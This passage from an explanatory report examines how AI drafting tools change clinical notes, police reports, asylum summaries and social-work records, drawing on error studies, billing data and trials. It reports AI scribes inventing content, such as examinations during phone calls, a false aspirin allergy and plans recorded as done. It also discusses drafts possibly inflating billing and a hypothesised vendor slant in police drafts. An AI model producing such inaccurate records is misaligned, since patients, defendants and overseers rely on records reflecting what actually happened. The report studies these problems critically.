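In one case from the same archive, the model's default wording is arguably better than the clinicians'. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched 66,297 pairs of drafted and signed sections for 251 terms that earlier research had classed as judgemental or blaming. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of drafted sections and 24.0% of signed ones. Clinicians removed 4,014 instances of these terms and added 7,253.

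These totals overstate how much stigma there is, because the software matched words regardless of context. The most common term in the drafts was "control", which usually doesn't imply blame in a note about blood pressure. The list also included "failure" and "non-alcoholic", which is part of the name of a common liver disease.

"States" and "apparently" account for 28% of the additions clinicians made to the drafts. "The patient states" is often a neutral formula, but "apparently" signals that the doctor doubts what the patient said, and it was not among the thirty most frequent terms in the drafts. Clinicians also added "unreliable" 13 times, "nonadherence" 12 times and "poor historian", a phrase for a patient who gives a confused account, 11 times. But they deleted "drunk", "unpleasant" and "demanding" more often than they added them.

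A draft that simply reports what the patient said gives the next doctor less reason to distrust the patient. This is an advantage, since the researchers cite earlier work linking language that conveys distrust to worse care. But a doctor who writes "apparently" may have a good reason, for example if the patient's story didn't fit the examination. Because "apparently" is also a hedge, the same edit can count as proper caution in a study of hedging and as disbelief in a study of stigma. Telling which it was would require the recording.

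### Plain words and clinical terms

AI scribes work from conversation, so their drafts may contain everyday words where a doctor would write a medical term. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary of 71,386 pairs of lay and clinical expressions to measure how often clinicians translate these words. They counted a translation only when the lay term disappeared from a section and its clinical equivalent appeared there.

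Across 71,173 pairs of draft and signed sections, clinicians replaced a lay term with a clinical one 7,576 times, in 5.8% of sections. These swaps accounted for about 1.2% of the lay terms that clinicians deleted. The most frequent were trivial, such as "therapy" becoming "treatment", while "high blood pressure" became "hypertension" in just ten sections. Lay terms fell by 28.1% between draft and signed note and clinical terms by 29.1%, so clinicians mostly cut text of both kinds.

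The drop in length that Cho and colleagues found may come partly from sections that clinicians deleted entirely. In their study of stigmatizing language, Zhou and colleagues excluded drafted sections that had no text in the signed note, about a third of the total. The remaining sections barely changed in length, averaging 205 words in the draft and 210 in the signed note.

Translation can also change the content. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a clinician rewrote "a disintegrating disc" as "a bulging disc". Those are different findings, and the clinician presumably relied on a scan or an examination. In another note, the clinician removed the clause "which she believes are related to her thyroid condition" and instead recorded the patient's concern about her thyroid levels. The edited version is easier to use in a chart, but it omits the patient's theory of her symptoms. In this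 second note, the draft was closer to the conversation than the signed version was, so not every difference between a draft and a signed note is a model error.

### How many notes contain an error?

To count errors, researchers need something to check the note against, such as a transcript. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes and compared each note with what people had said. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 were American visits from the Aci-bench dataset, and the team wrote the other 40, planting traps in 30 of them. One product wrote two versions of each note, and the total was 565 notes.

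The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 search every note twelve times, with eleven searches each limited to one kind of error and one search for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute every one of these, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, or roughly 265 distinct errors after merging repeats. At least one error appeared in 177 notes (31.3%; 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

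Many of the errors are specific and plausible, which presumably makes them easy to read past:

- In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. The note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a hospital to withhold an important treatment for a heart attack.
- A patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug that nobody had mentioned.
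- A heart tracing that the clinic still had to arrange appeared as already done.
- A doctor suggested a thumb splint, took it back in the next breath and chose a wrist brace. The note recorded the thumb splint as applied.

Two of the three products also wrote physical examinations into notes on telephone calls. In one call the doctor said aloud that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the note had an examination section describing the rash. Fox and colleagues counted 42 such findings, about 13 distinct errors, in ten consultations. The models seem to add an examination section by default, because most clinic notes have one, and fill it with details such as the patient's description of a rash. This is worse than putting a sentence in the wrong section, because later readers assume a doctor observed what an examination section describes.

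The products had no access to patient records, which in a real clinic would supply names and perhaps dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. The three products ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%, but the researchers warn against ranking them, partly because one received transcripts and the others audio.

Errors may also be more common for some patients than others. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026) cites a 2020 test in which five commercial speech-recognition systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved a lot since then, so the gap in today's scribes may be smaller. Transcript errors also don't always reach the note; in a test of scribe platforms that Zhou and colleagues cite, 19.5% did.

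### How the reviewing standard changes the count

The 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. Fox and colleagues measured this by reviewing a fifth of their notes again, with 1,295 candidate errors, using the same model and evidence and changing only the instruction. The lenient instruction was to flag any problem that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

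| Reviewer | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both with a tiebreak, strict instruction | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes have an error rate of 28% or 97%, depending on what counts as an error. Even with the same strict instruction, switching from one company's model to the other's doubles the rate.

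Clinicians' judgements suggest that the strict count is too low. A doctor on the research team and an independent clinician reviewed samples of the findings without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. They agreed with 32 of the 33 upheld errors and also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be errors, which puts their standard closer to the lenient one. However, they accepted 45 of 46 items in total, and the researchers acknowledge that clinicians may tend to agree with whatever someone flags. None of this establishes a true rate, but it shows that an error rate means little without the rule for counting errors, and that a hospital cannot compare two vendors' published figures unless both used the same rule.

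The strict rule also filters out some kinds of error more than others. The panel upheld 32.2% of candidate errors involving a wrong dose or measurement, which a reviewer can check against the transcript. It upheld only 4.5% of those involving plans or possibilities written as done or definite, because whether a statement is too firm is partly a matter of opinion. The census is therefore a poor guide to how often drafts overstate certainty, a problem the Irvine hedging study approached from the opposite direction.

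Omissions, meaning relevant things said but missing from the note, have the same difficulty. They made up 23.1% of the errors in the census but 54% to 86% in earlier audits with human reviewers. The rule explains part of the gap, since the panel often rejected an omission if the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Fox and colleagues also found that 15.4% of *notes* had an omission, close to the 18% in a pilot where doctors checked their own notes.

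### AI notes beside human notes

Doctors also make mistakes in notes, and the census had no notes by people to compare with its rate of one in three. One vendor's study, which Fox and colleagues cite, flagged invented content in 31% of notes by the vendor's AI scribe and in 20% of the notes doctors wrote about the same visits. The vendor has an interest in the result.

The broadest independent comparison, led by Ashok Reddy for the US Veterans Health Administration, tested 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers on five standardized primary-care cases. HealthDay (2026) reports that 30 raters, who did not know who had written each note, scored the notes out of 50 on qualities such as accuracy and organisation. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest for acute low back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 and the AI notes 20.3. The AI notes lost the most points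 on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

In the Australian trial, at Gold Coast Hospital, AI drafts scored slightly higher than doctors' notes, averaging 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6. Before the rollout, the scribe ran silently in five clinics while the doctors wrote their own notes. A senior clinician on the project team then scored both against a transcript. The AI drafts were better organised and more thorough but slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5).

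The Gold Coast result is much weaker evidence, with only 18 pairs of notes and a rater who belonged to the research team. But the two studies may not conflict, because the human notes were written under different conditions. The Gold Coast notes were ordinary ones by busy doctors, one of whom admitted writing very brief letters because longer ones took too much time. The Veterans note-takers worked from recorded cases as part of a study and presumably had time to do it well. An AI scribe can be more thorough than a doctor who is running late and still be less thorough than someone whose only task is to write a good note.

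The scoring method adds further doubt. Both studies used versions of the PDQI-9 questionnaire. Fox and colleagues cite an older study in which two raters used it to score 220 emergency-department notes, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averaging the scores of thirty raters removes much of that noise, which isn't possible with a single rater.

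Results from live use are also mixed. At Gold Coast, 88% of the 43 staff who answered a survey thought the scribe produced a good note, but 47% had seen it invent something. One wrote that it "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) summarises a randomized trial with 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles. The physicians reported "occasional" inaccuracies that mattered clinically, and did not strongly agree that the notes were as good as their own. Wolfe and Welsh describe an emergency department where AI notes were as good as those of human scribes for adults but worse for children.

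AI drafts do not consistently make notes longer or shorter. Wolfe and Welsh cite an outpatient study in which notes grew by about 20%. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that notes were about 690 characters shorter with an AI scribe, in a department where notes often ran past 10,000 characters.

### More diagnoses and higher bills

In the United States, the content of a note also affects what the visit costs. Doctors bill an ordinary clinic visit at one of several levels, up to level five, and insurers pay more for higher ones. The level depends on either the time spent or the complexity of the visit, including which problems the doctor dealt with. In Medicare Advantage, a version of the public insurance for older people run by private plans, the government pays plans more for members with more recorded diagnoses (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025, *Policy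 brief*). A scribe that lists more conditions can therefore raise payments in both systems.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not, before and after adoption, across 1.2 million visits. Adopters billed 0.04 more relative value units (the American scale for the size of a medical service) per visit and 1.81 more per week. The weekly increase is worth $3,044 a year per doctor at Medicare's prices. Insurers did not reject more of the adopters' claims.

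Adopters also saw 0.80 more patients a week, a 2.8% rise according to UCSF, which implies about 29 visits a week. At 0.04 extra units each, those visits would account for about 1.2 of the 1.81 extra units. More than half the gain therefore probably came from billing more per visit, and the rest from seeing more patients. This split is rough because the per-visit and weekly figures come from different samples.

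Less rigorous figures show similar increases. Dai and colleagues cite a study at Texas Oncology, a cancer-care group, in which recorded diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. They also cite a 14% rise, reported by the scribe's vendor, in the diagnoses that affect Medicare Advantage payments at Riverside Health in Virginia. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) covers a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, in which one health system gained $1,004 a month per provider. That is about four times the UCSF figure, but UCSF used Medicare's prices, and private insurers often pay more.

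Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI enabled scribing* covers insurance claims from 2018 to 2024 at six health systems that had adopted scribes. Visits shifted towards higher billing levels at all six. The share of high-level visits rose by roughly 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established ones, according to HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*, a summary on a medical-coding site. But American rules for choosing the level of these visits changed in 2021, so some of the rise may have nothing to do with scribes.

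These increases have two possible explanations. One is that the old notes left things out. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, says in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* that doctors had probably been billing too little, because their notes were incomplete or because they feared fraud law. Dai and colleagues agree that busy clinicians often leave out longstanding conditions. A randomized trial cited by Wolfe and Welsh also supports this explanation, since a scribe improved compliance with diagnosis coding rules.

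The other explanation is inflation, and insurers' data give it some support. Emerson (2026), in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*, reports an analysis by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, which estimates that AI-assisted coding in hospitals helped add $942 million to its members' costs between 2023 and 2025. The analysis covers software that searches hospital charts for billable conditions, so it is not evidence about scribes alone. About 70% of the added cost came from secondary diagnoses such as anaemia after bowel surgery, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), and the association found no matching change in treatment. The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis lacked the context needed to judge the tools. Companies that sell billing software blame the billing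 system itself, according to LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026).

Both explanations can be true of the same note. A patient with a slightly low blood count after surgery does have anaemia, so recording it makes the chart more complete. But if nobody treats it, recording it means the insurer pays more for the same care. Choosing which conditions to leave out is also part of a doctor's job, as it was for the emergency doctors in Boston. A scribe that lists every condition mentioned may get each one right and still give a false idea of what the visit was about.

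Billing data alone cannot show whether the old notes left things out or the scribe's notes inflate the visits, as Holmgren and colleagues acknowledge about their own results. The UCSF finding on rejected claims doesn't help much, because an insurer checking a claim usually sees the same paperwork that justifies the higher level. In a better test, coders who had not seen the notes would listen to recordings of a random sample of visits, some with a scribe and some without, and decide which problems the doctor had dealt with. If the scribe group's bills matched the coders' judgement and the other group's bills fell short of it, the old notes had left things out. If the scribe group's bills went beyond it, the scribe's notes had inflated the visits. Dai and colleagues already recommend random audits of signed notes against audio, though for a different purpose.

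Insurers are already adjusting payments without such a test. Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson institute, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers privately agree that AI scribes raise billing levels. She said that many insurers now look for doctors with unusually many level-four and level-five visits and pay them at one level lower, about $50 less per visit. This reduces payments for accurate notes as well as inflated ones.

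### Are clinicians' notes becoming more alike?

No published study appears to have directly measured whether different clinicians' notes become more alike once they use the same AI scribe. The essay experiments suggest that they would, and clinicians keep enough of the drafted text to make this plausible. In 21 pairs of drafts and final notes from Gold Coast, clinicians used 58% of the AI text word for word.

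The nearest evidence is from Cho and colleagues, who grouped 207 Irvine clinicians by how much they changed the medical vocabulary of their AI drafts. Most, 175, edited moderately. Another 28 changed so much that they had probably restructured the whole note, and four left the vocabulary of every draft unchanged. The groups did not differ significantly by specialty, so the amount of editing seems to depend more on the individual clinician than on the specialty.

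If the same holds for wording in general, heavy editors' notes would stay distinctive, while the lightest editors' notes would resemble one another about as much as the drafts do. But Cho and colleagues measured how far each clinician moved from the draft, not how similar the clinicians' notes were to each other. Two doctors who both edit heavily could still end up with similar notes if they make the same changes.

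Researchers could already answer part of the question with the Irvine archive. They could compare the average similarity between different clinicians' drafts with the average similarity between their signed notes, which would show how much variety editing restores. To find out whether scribes make notes more alike than before, they would also need notes from before the pilot, and notes from colleagues who never used a scribe to account for changes that affected everyone. They would have to compare visits of the same kind, because two notes about high blood pressure resemble each other whoever writes them, and account for the similarity that templates already cause.

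## What do AI drafts change in police reports and other legal records?

In the Irvine clinics, researchers could compare each draft with the signed note because the record system kept both. That comparison has rarely been possible for police reports. Draft One, the best-known tool for drafting them, discarded the model's text once the officer had copied it out. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, quoted a product manager at Axon, the tool's maker, as saying this was deliberate because stored drafts would create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. This may be changing. EFF reports that California now requires forces to keep the first draft, and Axon's current manual lists a report on retained originals. Most of the evidence so far concerns finished reports that officers wrote from full drafts, and nobody seems to have studied inline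 suggestions in police work.

### From body camera to narrative

Draft One, a tool from Axon, the largest maker of body-worn cameras, drafts police reports from the cameras' audio. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process. When the officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and speech-recognition software transcribes it. About five minutes later, the officer can request a draft. The officer selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length between about 200 and 800 words. A language model then writes the narrative from the transcript, these entries and instructions that Axon does not publish. Since spring 2026, the tool has also asked the officer questions before drafting, such as what they did and why (Axon release notes, 2026).

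The draft has a gap marked INSERT wherever the audio lacked information, and the officer can't submit the report until no gaps remain. A police force can also turn on two checks. One deliberately inserts obvious errors that the officer must remove, and the other requires the officer to change a minimum amount of text. Before submitting, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report and are willing to testify to its accuracy.

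These checks make the officer handle the text, but they can't test whether it is true. The officer can delete a gap instead of filling it. An officer can find an absurd planted sentence with a quick read, but has to remember the street to notice that its name is wrong. The guide also lets officers copy up to half the draft, in 250-character pieces, before the statement appears.

Axon writes in its product sheet *Draft One* that "Creativity is turned off to prevent speculation or embellishment". This presumably means that the model nearly always picks the most probable next word, which would not stop it from repeating a wrong default, as in the hundred notes that all say the patient tripped.

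### What the microphone misses

In an invented case, an officer arrives at a fight outside a bar. One man accuses another of throwing the first punch, and the accused man keeps saying "yeah" while the officer repeats the accusation to him. The accused man has scratches on his forearms and steps back with his palms raised whenever his accuser comes near. Behind the officer, a bystander says, "He had a bottle," but the officer is talking and doesn't hear.

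A draft from the audio would probably include the bottle, but it would leave out the scratches and the raised palms because nobody mentioned them. It might also record the "yeah" as a confession when the man only meant that he was listening, a mistake EFF warns about.

Axon acknowledges in its guide that a draft cannot contain what nobody said aloud, and advises officers to describe what they see while they work, repeat people's answers back to them and ask more questions. So the tool can change how officers behave at the scene as well as how they write. Some of this is good practice anyway. But if an officer says "he's getting aggressive" for the microphone, that interpretation enters the transcript, and the draft may repeat it as fact.

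Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, says in RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that unspoken signs often matter more than words, especially when someone is lying. Some rival tools try to capture these signs. Code Four, made by a start-up, uses the camera's video as well as its sound. That might capture a gesture such as raised palms, but the software would then have to interpret it.

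### Why the wording matters

A police report is often the only official account of an incident. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, lists the decisions a report affects, including whether there was probable cause (enough reason to suspect a crime to justify an arrest) and whether the suspect stays in jail before trial. The report also affects plea bargains, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter charge or sentence. Most American criminal convictions come from pleas, so a case can end without anyone comparing the report closely with the footage.

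Whether a search is legal also depends on what the officer knew at the time, because an officer needs a reason before starting one. If the officer outside the bar searched the second man without having heard the bystander, the bottle can't justify the search, but a report that says "a witness stated that he had a bottle" suggests that it could.

Police forces see this same feature as an advantage. The COPS Office, the US Justice Department's office for supporting local policing, reports that users value drafts for capturing speech the officer didn't notice or doesn't remember. In an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2024), an Oklahoma City sergeant praised a draft that contained a fact he didn't remember hearing. The draft with the bottle is a better account of what happened outside the bar but a worse account of what the officer knew. A report could give both accounts if it marked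 which details the officer learned only from the recording, but a draft written as one continuous first-person story doesn't do this by default.

### Time savings

Axon's 2024 launch publicity for Draft One quoted an officer whose force had reportedly cut report-writing time by 82%. That figure came from officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *No Man's Hand* by randomly assigning 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual. They used the police record system to measure the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports.

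The table gives their estimates, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Reports included | Effect of Draft One on minutes per report | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 755 | −29.7 | −107 to +48 |
| Without the longest 5% | +2.9 | −4 to +10 |
| Under one hour | +0.4 | −3 to +4 |

The estimate in the first row is imprecise because some reports stayed open for many hours, which made the times vary about eleven times as widely as the researchers had assumed when they planned the trial. The other rows are more precise. Without the longest reports, officers in the control group took about 47 minutes per report, so an 82% cut would have saved nearly 40 minutes. The data rule out a saving that large, as well as the halving that Axon advertised as recently as October 2026, but they don't rule out a saving of a few minutes. Leaving out long reports could hide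 a benefit if the tool helped most with those, but the analysis on a logarithmic scale, which keeps every report and gives less weight to extremes, also found almost no difference.

Adams and colleagues suggest two reasons why Draft One did not save time in the trial. Many officers already used templates for common incidents, and much of the work is data entry, such as creating a separate record for every witness and every piece of property. The trial covered one force and a 2024 version of the tool built on GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about current versions. It does show that officers' impressions of time saved are unreliable. *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 48% of officers who had used Draft One said in a survey after the trial that it saved time.

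Later trials by police forces had mixed results. Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months because checking the drafts used up much of the time saved, according to EFF. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, dropped it for a similar reason, after turning on a setting that plants errors in drafts to make deputies read carefully. In nearby Heber City, which left that setting off, a sergeant said he was saving six to eight hours a week. Time savings measured with the setting off come partly from officers spending less time checking drafts.

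### Report quality

Developers' own evaluations favour the drafts. Axon had 24 outside experts score narratives without knowing which came from Draft One. They rated Draft One's narratives higher on terminology and coherence, and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) compared 113 pairs of reports and found that terminology rose from 3.97 to 4.20 out of 5 and coherence from 3.75 to 4.05.

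The main independent test used reports from the Manchester trial. Adams and other researchers sent 80 of them, 20 written with Draft One, to 92 police supervisors who had approved reports for an average of about 22 years. The supervisors did not know which reports involved AI and guessed no better than chance. They rated the AI-assisted reports significantly less accurate (*p* = 0.038), but their ratings of overall quality showed no clear difference. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) quotes Adams's estimate that the effect would move a typical report from about the 50th to the 36th percentile for accuracy.

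The AI-assisted reports also scored lower on all six qualities analysed. If the tool made no difference and the scores were independent, the chance of all six differing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031. But the scores are not independent, because the same supervisors gave all six to the same reports, so the evidence is weaker than this figure implies. The accuracy result has a similar weakness, because testing six qualities makes it more likely that one will reach statistical significance by chance. With only 20 AI-assisted reports from one force, the finding is suggestive at best.

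It also measures how accurate a report seems to an experienced reader. Fox and colleagues compared a large set of clinical notes with recordings and counted the errors, but nobody appears to have done the same for police reports. The recordings exist, since the tool can't work without them. Axon says that its tests found no significant racial differences in the drafts' completeness, consistency or severity of wording. It promised a fuller report on those tests in April 2024, but a local newspaper couldn't find one in late 2025.

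The supervisors' approval decisions may matter more than their scores. They approved about 22% of reports on first reading whether or not AI had helped, although they rated the AI-assisted ones less accurate and less complete. The reports written with Draft One also used longer words and were harder to read, but the supervisors' scores didn't reflect this. The experts in the developers' studies may have rewarded formal vocabulary as better terminology.

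Adams and colleagues also say that drafts might make officers' reports more alike, with fewer details specific to each incident. Nobody seems to have measured this. A review in Jotwell, a legal journal, points out that many reports were already close to boilerplate. Some of that detail may therefore have been lost before AI arrived.

### The officer who became a frog

According to Sergeant Rick Keel of the Heber City police in Utah, an AI tool wrote in a draft report that an officer had turned into a frog, after picking up dialogue from the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Keel told the local station FOX 13 in *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* that this was when the force "learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports". Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* brought the draft national attention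 in January 2026.

The details of the incident are uncertain. FOX 13 placed it in December 2025, in a story about Heber City's trial of Code Four, while WDBO, a Florida radio station, named Draft One as the software. Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that the city's police chief told the story to the council in late October, before the trial began. He said he had heard it from his son-in-law, an officer in West Jordan, another Utah city, and in his version the film was *Harry Potter*. Either similar mistakes happened twice or the same story was told about two different forces.

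The mechanism is plausible in both versions, because a transcript doesn't separate people in the room from voices on a television. The chief had thought that the rest of the report "really looks like an officer wrote it". The frog was an easy mistake to spot, but if the television had been showing a crime drama, the draft might have contained a threat that nobody in the house made, and an officer who was busy in another room might not have corrected it.

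### How a draft could change an officer's memory

People's memories of an event change when they later read or hear wrong information about it. This is called the misinformation effect, and the University of Portsmouth describes it as one of the most robust findings in psychology. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), an ACLU paper, applies the effect to AI drafts. An officer who reads a fluent account of an incident before writing their own may absorb its details and later testify to them sincerely. Officers who use Draft One sign a statement that the report matches "my recollection of the reported events", but they sign it after reading the draft, which may already have changed that recollection.

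Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested how errors in AI-generated reports affected 432 people. Participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report of it, which contained errors for some participants, and then took memory tests. The errors worsened their memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially among people who identified strongly with the police. Actively looking for errors and watching body-camera footage largely reduced the effect, though the team described the protection as "partial" in a conference abstract.

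The participants had only read about the incident, and an officer who was there should remember it better. But officers attend many similar calls and may testify a year or more later. In an experiment where people wrote a statement and then corrected it against their own body-camera video, they removed errors but also true details that the camera hadn't recorded. Anderson (2025) notes that some officers want to see their footage before writing because they fear that inconsistencies will damage their credibility. So the risk to memory existed before AI drafts, but a draft can also introduce errors that are not in the footage.

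A second argument applies even when the draft has no errors. Adams, a former police officer, says in the RTI podcast that writing is a way of thinking, and that people remember a report they wrote better than one they checked. He recommends that officers begin with their own notes or spoken account, let the model put them in order, and then edit every sentence. Draft One lets officers dictate or type details before drafting. But according to Axon's guide, the tool records only that an officer gave this narration, not its content, so a court would lack the best evidence of what the officer remembered before reading the draft.

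### Could a vendor gain from the wording?

Axon sells Draft One as well as the Tasers, cameras, drones and licence-plate readers that officers use in the incidents they report. *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Stanley, 2026) argues that such companies have an interest in how their products appear in reports. Its main example predates AI drafting. Vigilant Solutions, which made licence-plate readers, recommended in a training slideshow that officers leave the equipment out of reports where possible. Motorola Solutions, which later bought Vigilant, now sells an AI report tool too.

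Stanley doubts that any company is slanting drafts yet and offers no evidence that one is. He argues that the companies have a motive to do so and that nobody outside can check. The AI's instructions are secret, and a few added words about how to describe equipment could affect every report that mentions it. An officer would notice if a draft left out the Taser they had fired, and the weapon keeps its own firing log. It would be harder to notice if a draft left out a licence-plate reader that prompted a stop, since the alert may come before anyone speaks on camera.

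Outsiders could test for a slant without seeing the vendor's instructions. They could have actors stage the same incident several times, changing only the equipment's brand, and compare how prominently each draft mentions the device and how it describes the result. They would have to repeat the test after each update, because the vendor can change its instructions at any time.

### How forces, Axon and prosecutors respond

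Forces mainly want these tools because they are short of staff. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026) describes this motive in Michigan in October 2026. Use can grow quickly once a force adopts a tool. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 Draft One reports from the four months to March 2025. Heber City's police chief argues that quality can improve too, because an officer with ten reports waiting leaves things out and the software doesn't tire. If an officer misses an error, he says, a supervisor and then the records department will review the report. The experiment with the 92 supervisors gives some reason to doubt that safeguard, since they noticed that something was worse but approved the reports at the same rate.

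Axon compares Draft One with the phone lines many officers already use to dictate reports for someone else to type. Both save officers typing, but a dictated report starts from the officer's memory, while a Draft One report usually starts from a transcript. Axon's newer feature, which lets officers narrate an incident without a recording, is much closer to dictation and avoids most of the objections about memory.

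Prosecutors, who rely on police reports in court, disagree about whether to accept those drafted with AI. King County in Washington State, which includes Seattle, refuses narratives that officers produced with AI. Its chief deputy prosecutor wrote that some errors are "so small that they will be missed in review", according to EFF (2024). Santa Clara County in California suggested that officers disclose their use of the tool. In Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, the prosecutor urged caution in September 2026, when a small but growing number of the state's police forces were using AI for reports, according to KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026). In *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025), Fair and Just Prosecution, a network of reform-minded prosecutors, calls for independent testing with public results. Such tests have now measured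 writing time and perceived quality, but apparently not how often the drafts are wrong.

### Asylum interviews, courts, probation and lawyers' notes

Outside policing, the clearest figures come from asylum decisions in Britain. The Home Office tested a tool that summarises transcripts of the long interviews on which officials partly base their decisions. Its evaluation, published in 2025, found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the department removed those summaries from the pilot. Officials saved an average of 23 minutes per case.

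This tool is less risky than Draft One in one respect, because the full transcript stays on file and an official can check the summary against it. But asylum decisions often depend on whether the applicant's story is consistent. If an applicant first says that soldiers came "in the winter, maybe January" and later says "February", a summary might give only one month, which hides the discrepancy, or give both without the "maybe", which makes the applicant's uncertainty look like a contradiction. An error rate that counts wrong facts and missing references might not include the second kind of change, since both months are in the transcript.

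The evidence is thinner for courts, probation and lawyers' offices, and results from one kind of record don't carry over easily to another. A court transcript is supposed to be word for word, so the main risk is a misheard or missing word, which the lawyers who were present can challenge. A probation officer's note is a summary, like a clinical note. A court may later use it to decide whether the person it describes has broken the terms of their release, and that person may not see it until then. Notes of a lawyer's meeting with a client are usually confidential by law, so outside researchers can rarely compare them with what people said. The best evidence on all three would come from comparing the records with recordings, as researchers have done for clinical notes, but a law firm would probably have to do this itself.

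## What do AI drafts change in social-work records?

A case note is a social worker's record of a visit, call or meeting about a person or family. Social workers draw on the file of these notes when they write the longer assessments that support formal decisions. In adult care, these decisions include how much help someone gets with washing, meals or leaving the house. In safeguarding, the work of protecting people from abuse and neglect, they include whether to investigate a family. In the most serious cases, courts rely partly on these records when deciding whether to remove a child from their parents.

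Adults who were in care as children may also ask for their files years later to find out what happened and why. Stephen Morgan, who directs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, in southern Scotland, calls the file "a record of their life - not just a social work record" in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a 2026 webinar by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. A vague note might lack the detail these readers are looking for, even if it made no difference to any decision.

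*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that estimated social workers spend at least 68% of their time on text of some kind. The evidence on how AI changes social-work records covers full drafts and summaries, but nobody seems to have studied inline suggestions in social work.

### What the tools produce

The best-known British tool is Magic Notes, made by Beam. The social worker records a conversation on a phone, and the software transcribes it and fits the content into a template the worker has chosen. The worker edits the result and pastes it into the council's record system.

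The choice of template changes what the note contains. Morgan told the webinar that the general-meeting template keeps small talk, such as the weather or a football result, while the supervision template removes it from the same conversation. His council gave Beam 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good case notes to build a custom template from, because he thinks a generic template is more likely to produce stigmatising, artificial-sounding text. The council also has Beam delete each transcript within 90 days, and once a transcript is deleted, nobody can check the note against it.

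Morgan describes the tool as "a Dictaphone and a typist". This fairly describes the transcription, but a typist doesn't decide which parts of a conversation to leave out. Jed Meers, a legal researcher at the University of York, said at the same event that the comparison works only while the tool does no more than record and type.

Many social workers also use general office assistants and chatbots. *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* (Rothera and Macdonald, 2025) quotes one who uses a model to rewrite emails to sound more empathetic or more stern, and to suggest changes to the analysis in assessments. Another records a spoken account and has a chatbot turn it into detailed case notes. A third uses AI to analyse data from assessments and support decisions. Using AI for analysis goes well beyond note-taking, because the analysis is where a social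 worker says what the facts mean for the person.

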